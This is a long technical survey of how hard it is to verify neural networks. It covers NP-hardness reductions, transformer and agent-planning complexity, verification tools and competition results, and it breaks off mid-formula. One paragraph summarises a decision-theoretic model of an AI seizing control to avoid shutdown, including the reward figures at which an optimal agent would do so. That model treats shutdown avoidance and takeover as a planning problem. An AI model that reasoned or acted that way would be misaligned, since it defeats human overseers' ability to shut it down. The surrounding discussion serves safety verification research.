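The eight clauses on a, b and c give a network with 32 ReLU units. Every assignment fails exactly one clause, so the maximum output is 7/3. If we replace the clause (a or b or c) with a second copy of one of the others, every clause contains a negation. Setting all three variables to false then satisfies all eight, and the maximum rises to 8/3. Under a specification that the output never exceeds 5/2, the first network is safe and the second is not.

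For any other formula, one can set the threshold halfway between (m − 1)/3 and m/3. The network is then safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and rounding any counterexample gives an assignment that satisfies the formula. As with the toy programs that encoded SAT, translating the formula into a network is fast, so verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

### Why the combinations multiply

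Once a verifier knows which units are on, it only has to solve an easy linear program. The difficulty is that n units have 2ⁿ possible on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues observed that solvers that split ReLU units into cases can run into this growth in practice, so they work only for very small networks.

Many of the lists are impossible for any input. Each of the others corresponds to a region of the input space on which the network is linear. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each, the number of regions is at most about nʰᵈ. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, which gives a bound of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to check one at a time.

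A unit may also stay on, or stay off, throughout the box, in which case the verifier can treat it as linear instead of considering both cases. Katz and colleagues could ignore many ReLU units in this way, which shrank the search by an order of magnitude or more. By Sälzer and Lange's argument, the whole problem takes only polynomial time if the number of units that can switch has a fixed limit. Small boxes tend to be easier to check than large ones because fewer units switch inside them.

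Having few inputs also helps, but only somewhat. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, a verifier can go through all the regions in polynomial time. However, the number of inputs appears in the exponent, so each additional input can multiply the work by about n for every hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can run in time equal to a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. It also shows that deciding whether the output ever exceeds zero is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the networks can be arbitrarily deep.

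Froese and colleagues also concluded that going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method. That conclusion assumed the exponential time hypothesis, so it lost its support when the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. Their NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, and the result about the number of inputs rests on a weaker assumption, which can hold even though the hypothesis fails.

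Froese and colleagues proved that estimating a network's maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard, as is calculating it exactly. Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a million would have to distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already NP-hard. A fast verifier can still be sound if it calculates an upper limit on the output, but that limit isn't guaranteed to be close to the true maximum, so the verifier may reject safe networks.

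### Other properties of the same networks

Many properties that look quite different from avoiding a forbidden output region are exactly as hard to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives several that are coNP-complete for ReLU networks. One is monotonicity, which regulators require of some credit-scoring models, where it means that the risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Another is non-interference, which requires that the output not depend on the secret part of the input. A third is a form of fairness which requires that changing a protected attribute never change the classification.

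The proofs again turn a formula into a network. Wurm builds a network that outputs 1 for some input if the formula is satisfiable and 0 for every input otherwise. If all the inputs are secret, this network satisfies non-interference exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. In practice, these results also let a solver for one of the problems handle the others, once someone has written the translation.

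Two of Wurm's problems are harder. The first is to decide whether an image classifier has a trigger, which is a patch of fixed values that makes it choose a certain class whatever the rest of the image contains. The problem combines "there is" (a patch) with "for every" (completion of the image), which makes it Σ2P-complete, at least if the patch can use only a finite set of values.

The second concerns faults in the memory that stores the weights. Suppose each weight may lie anywhere in a small range, and the verifier must determine whether some choice of weights and input leads to a forbidden output. This problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. This is true even for networks without on/off units, for which the ordinary verification problem is in P. The difficulty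 comes from unknown weights in successive layers multiplying one another, not from the number of on/off combinations.

### Counting the unsafe inputs

A network with one known counterexample may fail almost everywhere or only in one rare situation. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore studied how hard it is to count the unsafe inputs. They proved that counting them is complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. Counting is at least as hard as finding a violation, since a correct count shows whether there are any.

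Their proof uses the reduction from 3-SAT with inputs that are either 0 or 1, so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to one unsafe input. The unsafe 32-unit network, for example, has one unsafe input among its eight possible inputs. If inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, a region around that unsafe input is also unsafe, and it contains infinitely many points. Marzari and colleagues therefore divide the input space into a fine grid and calculate the violation rate, the share of grid points that are unsafe.

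One exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any unsafe point and whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. This took between three and four hours for small networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

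They also developed a faster randomised method that gives a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate, each correct with a probability of over 99%. For one ACAS Xu network, it found that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the box violates the property about distant, slow intruders. This range is much more informative than one counterexample, but the violation rate equals the probability of a violation in flight only if real situations are spread evenly over the box, which is unlikely.

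Such an estimate cannot replace a proof of safety either. Marzari and colleagues also ran the method on a property that holds for all 45 networks, and for the first network it estimated that between 0% and 2.26% of inputs were unsafe. The true rate is zero, but the estimate is equally compatible with a rate of 1%.

### Are the hard networks contrived?

Nobody would train the networks in these reductions. Their weights are exact fractions, and their units switch at exactly the points needed to encode the formula. The hardness might depend on this precision and disappear in a network with the messy weights that training produces.

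The simplex method for linear programs, which Katz and colleagues extended to handle ReLU units, takes exponential time on some specially constructed inputs but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2004 with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the worst possible input and small random noise then changes every number in it. They showed that the simplex method's average running time over the noise is polynomial whatever input the adversary chooses. The slow inputs must therefore be isolated and fragile, and would rarely arise by accident.

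Soltanalian applied the test to ReLU networks. The adversary chooses a network, and every weight and bias q becomes q + σZ, where Z is an independent random number from the standard bell curve and σ sets the size of the noise. The result is then rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the threshold stay the same. The theorem is:

**With σ = 2⁻¹¹, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every original network, unless NP is contained in BPP.**

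BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Complexity theorists generally assume that BPP does not contain all of NP. The noise level 2⁻¹¹ is about 0.0005, while the original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each unit has at most three inputs.

The proof starts from the four-unit network, but that network alone is not enough. However many clauses there are, the maximum output for a satisfiable formula may be only ⅓ higher than for an unsatisfiable one. A network for m clauses has up to 14m + 4 noisy numbers, and for large m their combined effect can easily exceed ⅓. The noise could then make a safe network unsafe, or the reverse, and the verifier's answer would no longer indicate whether the formula is satisfiable.

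Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger result, a theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001. It implies that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses, even when the formula is known to be one of the two kinds. For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the maximum output is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 if it is of the other kind. A threshold of 1,900 leaves a margin of 100 on each side. The noise shifts the output by at most about 54 on average, whatever the input, and a shift of 100 is extremely unlikely. Both the margin and the expected shift grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the same noise level works for networks of every size.

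If a verifier were fast on average over the noise, it could be used to decide whether a formula of Håstad's kind is satisfiable. One would build the formula's network, add the noise, run the verifier with a time limit and read "unsafe" as "satisfiable". This randomised procedure would run in polynomial time and rarely be wrong. Since Håstad's problem is NP-hard, every problem in NP would then be in BPP.

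The theorem shows that hardness does not always depend on perfectly aligned weights, and that hard cases need not be close to the threshold. In the example with 6,000 clauses, the unsafe network exceeds its threshold by 100, and the verifier still has no fast way to detect this. Trying random assignments would not help much, because a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, which gives an output of only about 1,750.

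However, the proof needs this wide margin. Soltanalian compared networks made of many copies of the 32-unit block, in which the difference between safe and unsafe either grew with the number of copies or came from a single block. As the number of copies rose from one to 128, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011 in the first kind of network but fell from about 0.0012 to less than 0.00001 in the second. The theorem therefore gives little information about large networks with one small, isolated flaw, since the noise could remove the flaw or add a new one.

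The theorem also does not apply to typical trained networks. The adversary still chooses the original network, and the noise changes it only slightly, so the theorem covers networks close to the worst cases. Training starts from a different network and selects weights for their performance on data, whereas the theorem adds independent noise to a network that encodes a formula. Soltanalian notes that the result does not rule out polynomial-time verification for networks with few units that can switch, with a fixed number of inputs, with special architectures, or with wide safety margins that come from training.

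## What happens to the cost when the system reads long inputs or runs for many steps?

The coNP-completeness result for ReLU networks covers a single pass from input to output, but a controller runs the same network many times a second, a language model reads prompts of very different lengths, and an agent may act for hours. The cost of verifying such systems depends on how long the input or the run can be. If the number of steps is unlimited, even a tiny network can be impossible to verify.

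### A small network applied repeatedly

*Iterated Narrow Networks* studies a ReLU network N that turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones and has at most four units in any layer. The system starts at a point x₀ and applies N again and again, so that xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ). The question is whether any starting point in a given box reaches a forbidden region within T steps. The answer's complexity depends on how T is written:

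| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| T in unary (a million takes a million marks) | NP-complete | A starting point, and a run short enough to check |
| T in binary (a million takes 20 digits) | NEXP-complete | A starting point, and a run that may be exponentially long |
| No limit | Undecidable | A run of any length |

The notation matters because T counts towards the size of the verifier's input. Polynomial time is enough to follow a run step by step when T is in unary, but in binary, 40 digits can specify a run of a trillion steps. The task for any particular T is the same in both notations, so the NEXP result means that no general method can skip ahead through a long run in time polynomial in the number of binary digits.

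The proof turns any Turing machine into such a network. A Turing machine has a tape of 0s and 1s, a head that reads one cell at a time and a finite set of internal states. The part of the tape to the right of the head becomes a single number x in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. A tape that begins 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. ReLU units can read the first cell by computing

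**b = 4 max(0, x − ½) − 4 max(0, x − ¾),**

which is 0 if the first digit is 1 and 1 if it is 3. Here b = 1. The network can then delete that digit by computing 4x − 1 − 2b, which gives 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4. A second number stores the tape to the left of the head, and moving the head means moving a digit from one number to the other. A few extra digits record the machine's state. Ordinary binary would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, and because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, which the continuous output of a ReLU network cannot do.

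The starting region causes a further difficulty because practical verifiers take a convex region, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points. A robustness check, for example, covers the box of all images within a small distance of a given image. But the numbers that encode tapes are scattered, with gaps between them, so a box also contains points with the digits 0 or 2, which encode nothing. Such a point might reach the forbidden region even though the machine never halts, and the reduction would fail, much as inputs of ½ broke the reduction by Katz and colleagues. A ReLU network cannot convert every point of the box into a valid encoding of its own tape, because the network is continuous, and a continuous function from a box to scattered points must send the whole box to one point. The network therefore uses its fourth number as a flag that starts at 0, rises if the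 network is about to read an invalid digit, and never falls. The forbidden region contains only points whose flag is still 0.

This construction needs exact arithmetic. Deleting a digit multiplies both x and any rounding error by 4, so a small error soon corrupts the tape. On a real computer the problem is decidable because memory is finite, but with 32 bits for each of the four numbers, a verifier might have to follow a run for 2¹²⁸ steps. The paper also conjectures that the two harder levels disappear for networks that never move two points further apart, because such networks cannot magnify digits in this way.

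Using smooth units instead of ReLU units doesn't help much. With six units per layer, verification is NP-complete for all the common smooth activation functions if T is in unary and the verifier may ignore borderline cases. If the verifier must handle those cases too, it is unclear whether verification is possible at all. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) showed that a procedure can exactly verify networks with sigmoid and tanh units if and only if one can decide every statement about real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski posed that problem in the 1950s, and it was still open when they wrote.

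### Long inputs to a transformer

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but its input can vary in length. At each position in the input, an attention layer scores the other positions for relevance and collects information from them. Real models use softmax attention, a weighted average in which a position with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that verification of transformers has so far received little study, and that theorists sometimes replace softmax with simpler rules. One such rule, unique hard attention, takes information only from the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost or the rightmost.

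Bergsträßer and colleagues proved their EXPSPACE-completeness result for transformers of this type. The problem is to decide whether a transformer accepts any input. If accepting an input means producing a forbidden output, the transformer is safe exactly when it accepts nothing. It is also EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether two such transformers accept the same inputs, as a developer might want to do after compressing a model.

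The difficulty comes from the ability of small transformers to count very far. In a worked example, a transformer accepts only strings such as

**0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#**

in which the four-bit number rises by one from block to block and only certain letters may follow one another. At each #, the transformer attends to the most recent earlier # and compares the numbers in front of the two. The shortest string it accepts has 16 blocks, or 96 symbols. For N-bit numbers, the transformer's size grows only polynomially in N, but the shortest string has 2ᴺ blocks.

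Bergsträßer and colleagues then place many such strings end to end, like the rows of a table with 2ᴺ columns. A position can attend to the most recent block with the same number, which is the cell directly above it. If each row holds the tape of a Turing machine one step after the row above, the transformer can check a complete record of the machine's run, as the first-order sentence did in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The machine can use its 2ᴺ cells as a binary counter, which takes at least 2^(2ᴺ) steps to count to the end. The shortest accepted input therefore has at least 2^(2ᴺ) rows, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. A counterexample exists, but it is too long for anyone to write down or run the transformer on.

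It is uncertain how far this applies to real models. Unique hard attention can recognise everything that fixed-precision softmax attention can, so a method that handled all hard-attention transformers would also cover fixed-precision softmax models, once someone had translated them. Hardness does not carry over in the same way, because the transformers that count that high might have no softmax equivalent of similar size. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that their conclusions hold for the fixed-precision arithmetic of real hardware. This is true of how the numbers are stored, but they leave open how compact softmax models can be. They also say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such compact transformers.

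The result depends on finding the most recent match. If every layer looks only backwards and breaks ties in favour of the earliest match, the problem drops to NEXP. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that the problem is also in NEXP for transformers with softmax or hard attention that store numbers in a fixed number of bits, let every position attend to every other, and mark positions with a signal that repeats periodically. If such a transformer accepts an extremely long input, some stretch of that input can be cut without changing the output, so the shortest accepted input is at most exponentially long. If the position signal can be arbitrary, the problem is NEXP-hard.

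### Softmax attention with unlimited precision

If precision can grow with the length of the input, verification becomes undecidable. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved this for a form of hard attention that averages over ties, using an elaborate position signal, but left the softmax case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) then proved it for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about position.

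Without information about position, a transformer can use only how often each token occurs. The proof treats these counts as the unknowns in a polynomial equation, such as a² − 2b² = 1, which has the solution a = 3, b = 2. To evaluate the equation, the transformer has to multiply counts, and it does so by averaging twice. Take the input aaabb, which has six positions including an end marker:

1. Every position attends equally to all six. The share of positions that hold an a is 3/6, or ½.
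2. A ReLU unit keeps this ½ at the two positions that hold a b and replaces it with 0 elsewhere.
3. A second average gives (2 × ½)/6, or 1/6, which is the product 3 × 2 divided by 6².

The transformer can add up such products to accept exactly those inputs whose counts solve the equation, so it accepts at least one input if and only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No procedure can decide this for every polynomial equation. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970, resolving Hilbert's tenth problem. One layer is not enough, but two are, because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones.

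Since every position gets equal weight, softmax and averaging hard attention give the same result here, so the proof does not depend on an idealised form of attention. However, the number of bits of precision must grow with the logarithm of the input's length, because with a fixed number of bits, a single token's share of the attention rounds to zero in a long enough input.

Trained transformers can learn at least simple versions of this arithmetic. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax models to recognise strings in which the number of b's is at most the kth power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of up to 500 letters and at least 94% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. These results make nonlinear counting look less contrived, but an inequality with two counts is far easier than the equations behind the undecidability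 proof.

Language models also read their own output. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can simulate a Turing machine, and with no limit on the steps, it can compute anything a computer can. Rice's theorem then applies to its behavioural properties.

### What a fixed context length changes

Every deployed model has a context length, which limits how many tokens it can process. If a counterexample has to fit within n tokens and n is written in unary, running the transformer on it takes polynomial time, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that this problem is NP-complete for any class of transformers that includes their hard-attention ones, and NEXP-complete if n is written in binary. They did not settle whether the hardness also holds for transformers that use only softmax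 attention. The two complexity classes are the same as for the repeated ReLU network.

For a deployed model, the unary version is usually more informative, since anyone who runs the model has to process every token anyway. With a context of a million tokens, a counterexample is a text file of a few megabytes, which is far smaller than an input with 10³⁰⁸ rows, and one run is enough to confirm it.

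Finding the file is harder. The 100-token prompts in the first section numbered about 10⁴⁷⁰, and with the same vocabulary there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs of a million tokens. A verifier that has to rule out all of them still faces a coNP problem.

The limit also applies only to what the model reads at one time. An agent can save notes to a file, clear its context and continue from the notes. The agent then resembles the network applied repeatedly, with the files in place of the four numbers, so the length of the whole run matters again.

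### Predicting what an agent will choose

An alternative to analysing an agent's network is to work out what the agent would do if it pursued a known goal as well as possible. A verifier could then ask whether the best plan begins with a forbidden action, such as disabling an off switch. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which lists the states of the environment, the actions available, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a) for taking it. The highest total reward that the agent can expect from state s with n steps left is

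**vₙ(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) vₙ₋₁(s′)],**

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. A method called value iteration starts from v₀ = 0 and applies this formula once per step. The best action is the one that gives the maximum.

The cost depends heavily on what the agent can observe:

| Setting | Fewer steps than states | No limit on steps |
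|---|---|---|
| One agent that observes the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Several agents with separate partial observations | NEXP-complete | Undecidable |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the results for a fully observed environment in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), and also showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete under partial observation. P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, but running many processors in parallel probably cannot speed them up much.

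Even with full observation, prediction becomes computationally hard if the number of steps is large but limited. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that deciding whether a given action is the best first move is EXPTIME-complete when the step limit is written in binary. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Removing the limit makes the problem easier, at least when rewards are discounted, because the best action then depends only on the current state. With a limit, the best action also depends on how many steps are left, and the way it changes with that number can be complex enough to encode a computation.

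The number of rounds that value iteration needs also depends on γ. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) gives environments in which this number is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) × log(1/(1 − γ)). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies it by 200, so predicting a far-sighted agent's choices takes much longer with this method. Linear programming also solves the problem in polynomial time.

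Partial observation is harder because the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. With two possible observations per step, there are about 10¹⁵ histories after 50 steps. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports that Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that, without a step limit, no procedure can decide in general whether a good enough plan exists. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) still gives a method that finds, in finite time, a plan within any chosen distance of the best, even for several agents. But a plan nearly as good as the best may start with a different action, so it does not always predict what an optimal agent would do.

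*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for several agents, even if there are only two and they share a goal. The proof uses a puzzle about filling a huge grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and both lose a point if the answers could not belong to the same correct tiling. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole grid. For a grid with a trillion squares, the environment needs only 80 steps to pick the two squares, so a very short interaction can require a plan with a trillion entries. The problem is easier in special cases, and *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it is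 NP-complete if the agents do not affect one another's surroundings or observations and together observe the full state.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies these results to an AI that could seize control to avoid being shut down. In the model, the AI earns a reward of r per step and faces a probability p of shutdown at each step. Seizing control removes that risk permanently but reduces the AI's total reward by C. With r = 1, p = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − C. An optimal agent would therefore seize control if C is 1 but not if it is 50. Saklakov argues that checking this incentive in a realistic environment may be intractable, because the verifier would have to solve the planning problem.

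The fully observed case gives this argument little support because it is tractable when the environment has few enough states to list. The argument is stronger for realistic environments, which have too many states to list. An environment described by 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that the best plan provably cannot be computed in polynomial time when the description is very compact or the agent lacks complete information.

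These limits apply to the agent as well as the verifier. If no feasible computation finds the best plan, a real agent does not find it either. It acts on some approximation, which a verifier cannot deduce from the goal alone. The verifier can predict the agent's action in one fully specified situation by running a copy of the agent, which takes as much computation as the agent itself uses. But to show that the agent never takes a forbidden action, the verifier has to cover every situation. For an agent with a limited context and a limited number of steps, this is again a coNP problem.

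## Which properties of real networks can be verified today, and at what size?

Several verifiers for trained networks are both sound and complete, at least for ReLU networks. Verification is coNP-complete for these networks, so the verifiers can take exponential time, but they finish within minutes on many small networks. They mostly check whether a network's output stays within limits when its input varies slightly.

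### Bounding the output layer by layer

Most leading verifiers begin by calculating limits on what each unit can output. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that lie between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

- a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The output is y = a + b, and the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5. The network is safe because the true maximum of y is 2, which it reaches, for example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

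Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper limit on y is too loose to prove the specification, because the method bounds a and b separately and doesn't account for their shared dependence on x₂. They can't both be 2, since a is 2 only if x₂ = 1 and b is 2 only if x₂ = −1.

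CROWN, a more precise method, keeps track of such dependencies by bounding each unit with straight lines. If a unit's total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

**max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).**

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so each unit outputs at most (z + 2)/2. Adding the two upper bounds cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y ≤ 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still above 2.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each unit outputs 1, but its upper bound is 1.5.

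CROWN also needs a line below each unit's output, and any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 works. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts λ separately for each unit to make the final limits as tight as possible.

All these methods are sound, because the true output always lies within the calculated limits. They are also fast but, as the example shows, incomplete. The limits can loosen quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced linear bounds with intervals in parts of some image classifiers. The output limits moved by about 4 to 6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by 750 or more in one with six layers.

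### Splitting on uncertain units

When the limits are too loose, a verifier can pick a unit that may be on or off and treat the two cases separately. This is called branch and bound. In the example, it first splits on a:

1. If a is off, then y = b, which is at most 2.
2. If a is on, then y is at most (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which can still be as high as 3. The verifier therefore splits on b too.
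   - If b is off, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
   - If b is on, then y = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

The output stays below 2.5 in every case, so the network is safe. The verifier needed three cases instead of all four combinations because it did not have to split the first case further. If the specification had been y ≤ 1.5, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would have been a counterexample. Many tools search for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

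Branch and bound is sound. It is also complete for ReLU networks, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed as active or inactive. With smooth units, a verifier can keep narrowing the range of each unit but may never settle a borderline case. For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, some tools split the input box instead of the units.

The best-known tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, builds the on/off conditions into the calculation of the limits, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for each case. A graphics processor can then handle thousands of cases at once, but memory becomes a constraint as well as time. For the classifier with six layers of 256 units, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the weights take up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes take up about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier processes 4,096 cases together.

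### Exact solvers

Other complete verifiers build on general-purpose solvers. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced with their hardness proof, treats each ReLU unit's input and output as separate variables. It finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, then repairs units whose output isn't max(0, input). If it has to repair the same unit too often, it splits on that unit. Its successor, Marabou, can also add up how far each unit's output is from this value and try to reduce the total to zero.

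Mixed-integer programming gives each uncertain unit a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. The unit's output v then has to satisfy

**v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ uδ and v ≤ z − l(1 − δ),**

which forces v = z if δ = 1 and v = 0 if δ = 0. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints give exactly the upper line that CROWN uses. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from SAT solvers and records combinations of unit states that have turned out to be impossible, so that it never explores them again.

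All of these solvers are sound and complete in principle, but they can run out of time when many units are uncertain. The first checks of the ACAS Xu networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 standard instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

### Competition results

That result comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, eleven teams took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). An instance is one network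 with one specification and a time limit, which ranged from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of these instances, or 94%. It proved 1,982 safe and found counterexamples for the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. PyRAT came third with 79%, and NeuralSAT came fourth with 78%.

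The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on seven of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly ±1 weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
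| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tiny sentence classifiers account for almost a third of all instances. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. Many of the remaining instances are also fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits, solved 46% of the main track.

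Parameter count is a poor guide to verification difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance and only 61.5% of the transformer ones. Some of the VGG-16 specifications let only one pixel vary, which probably leaves few units uncertain. The transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple linear-bound method could verify, so 61.5% is not an estimate for typical images. Another benchmark uses networks rewritten so that more units can switch while the outputs stay the same, which makes the same function harder to verify.

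Longer time limits help, but they still leave some properties undecided. In a benchmark of six image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 properties. It timed out on 2,994 of them, including about one in seven of the properties for one network.

One benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as the hardness proofs do. Four tools solved all 100 instances. The formulas have at most 100 variables, and modern SAT solvers usually handle random formulas of that size easily.

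Verifiers also contain bugs, so a method that is sound in theory may be unsound when implemented. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Wrong "safe" results are the hardest to detect. A tool called ACT received full marks on a vision-transformer benchmark by outputting "safe" for all 200 instances. The benchmark leaves out nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a program that always outputs "safe" would have received the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its score is weak evidence that verifiers can handle these transformers.

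A verifier's result can also differ from the deployed network's behavior on inputs very close to the limit, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds to finite precision. The 2026 competition checked every counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment. This makes the results reproducible, but a different environment could still give a different answer in borderline cases.

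### What the specifications cover

The most commonly verified property is local robustness. The verifier takes one correctly classified input and checks whether every input within a small distance of it gets the same class. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only those close to one image.

Controller specifications cover larger regions of the input space. One benchmark contains networks for control tasks with two to six state variables, and the property must hold throughout the allowed state space. The property is that a safety condition, once met, remains met at the next step. If the model of the system's motion is right, proving this can support a claim about runs of any length without following each run. The leading tools solved all 12 instances, half of them by finding counterexamples.

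Other specifications limit the error of a network that predicts power flows, or require monotonicity, meaning that a larger input never lowers the output. An extended track introduced 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, and five tools together found all 50 to be false. A new specification language lets users write properties that compare several networks, or several runs of one network.

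The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to chatbot safety. One detects whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, and the other concerns medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which is treated as a point. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the points for various rewordings of it. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right class.

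This leaves out the language model that produces the numbers. A rewording that nobody tried may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The 662 counterexamples therefore don't show that 662 sentences have a harmful rewording, and the 418 proofs don't cover every rewording of the other sentences.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks, but its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to a new classifier g, which can be built from any classifier f. To classify an input x, g adds random noise to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy and outputs the most common class.

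Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and f gives the most common class with probability p, which is more than ½. Then g gives the same class to every input closer to x than

**R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),**

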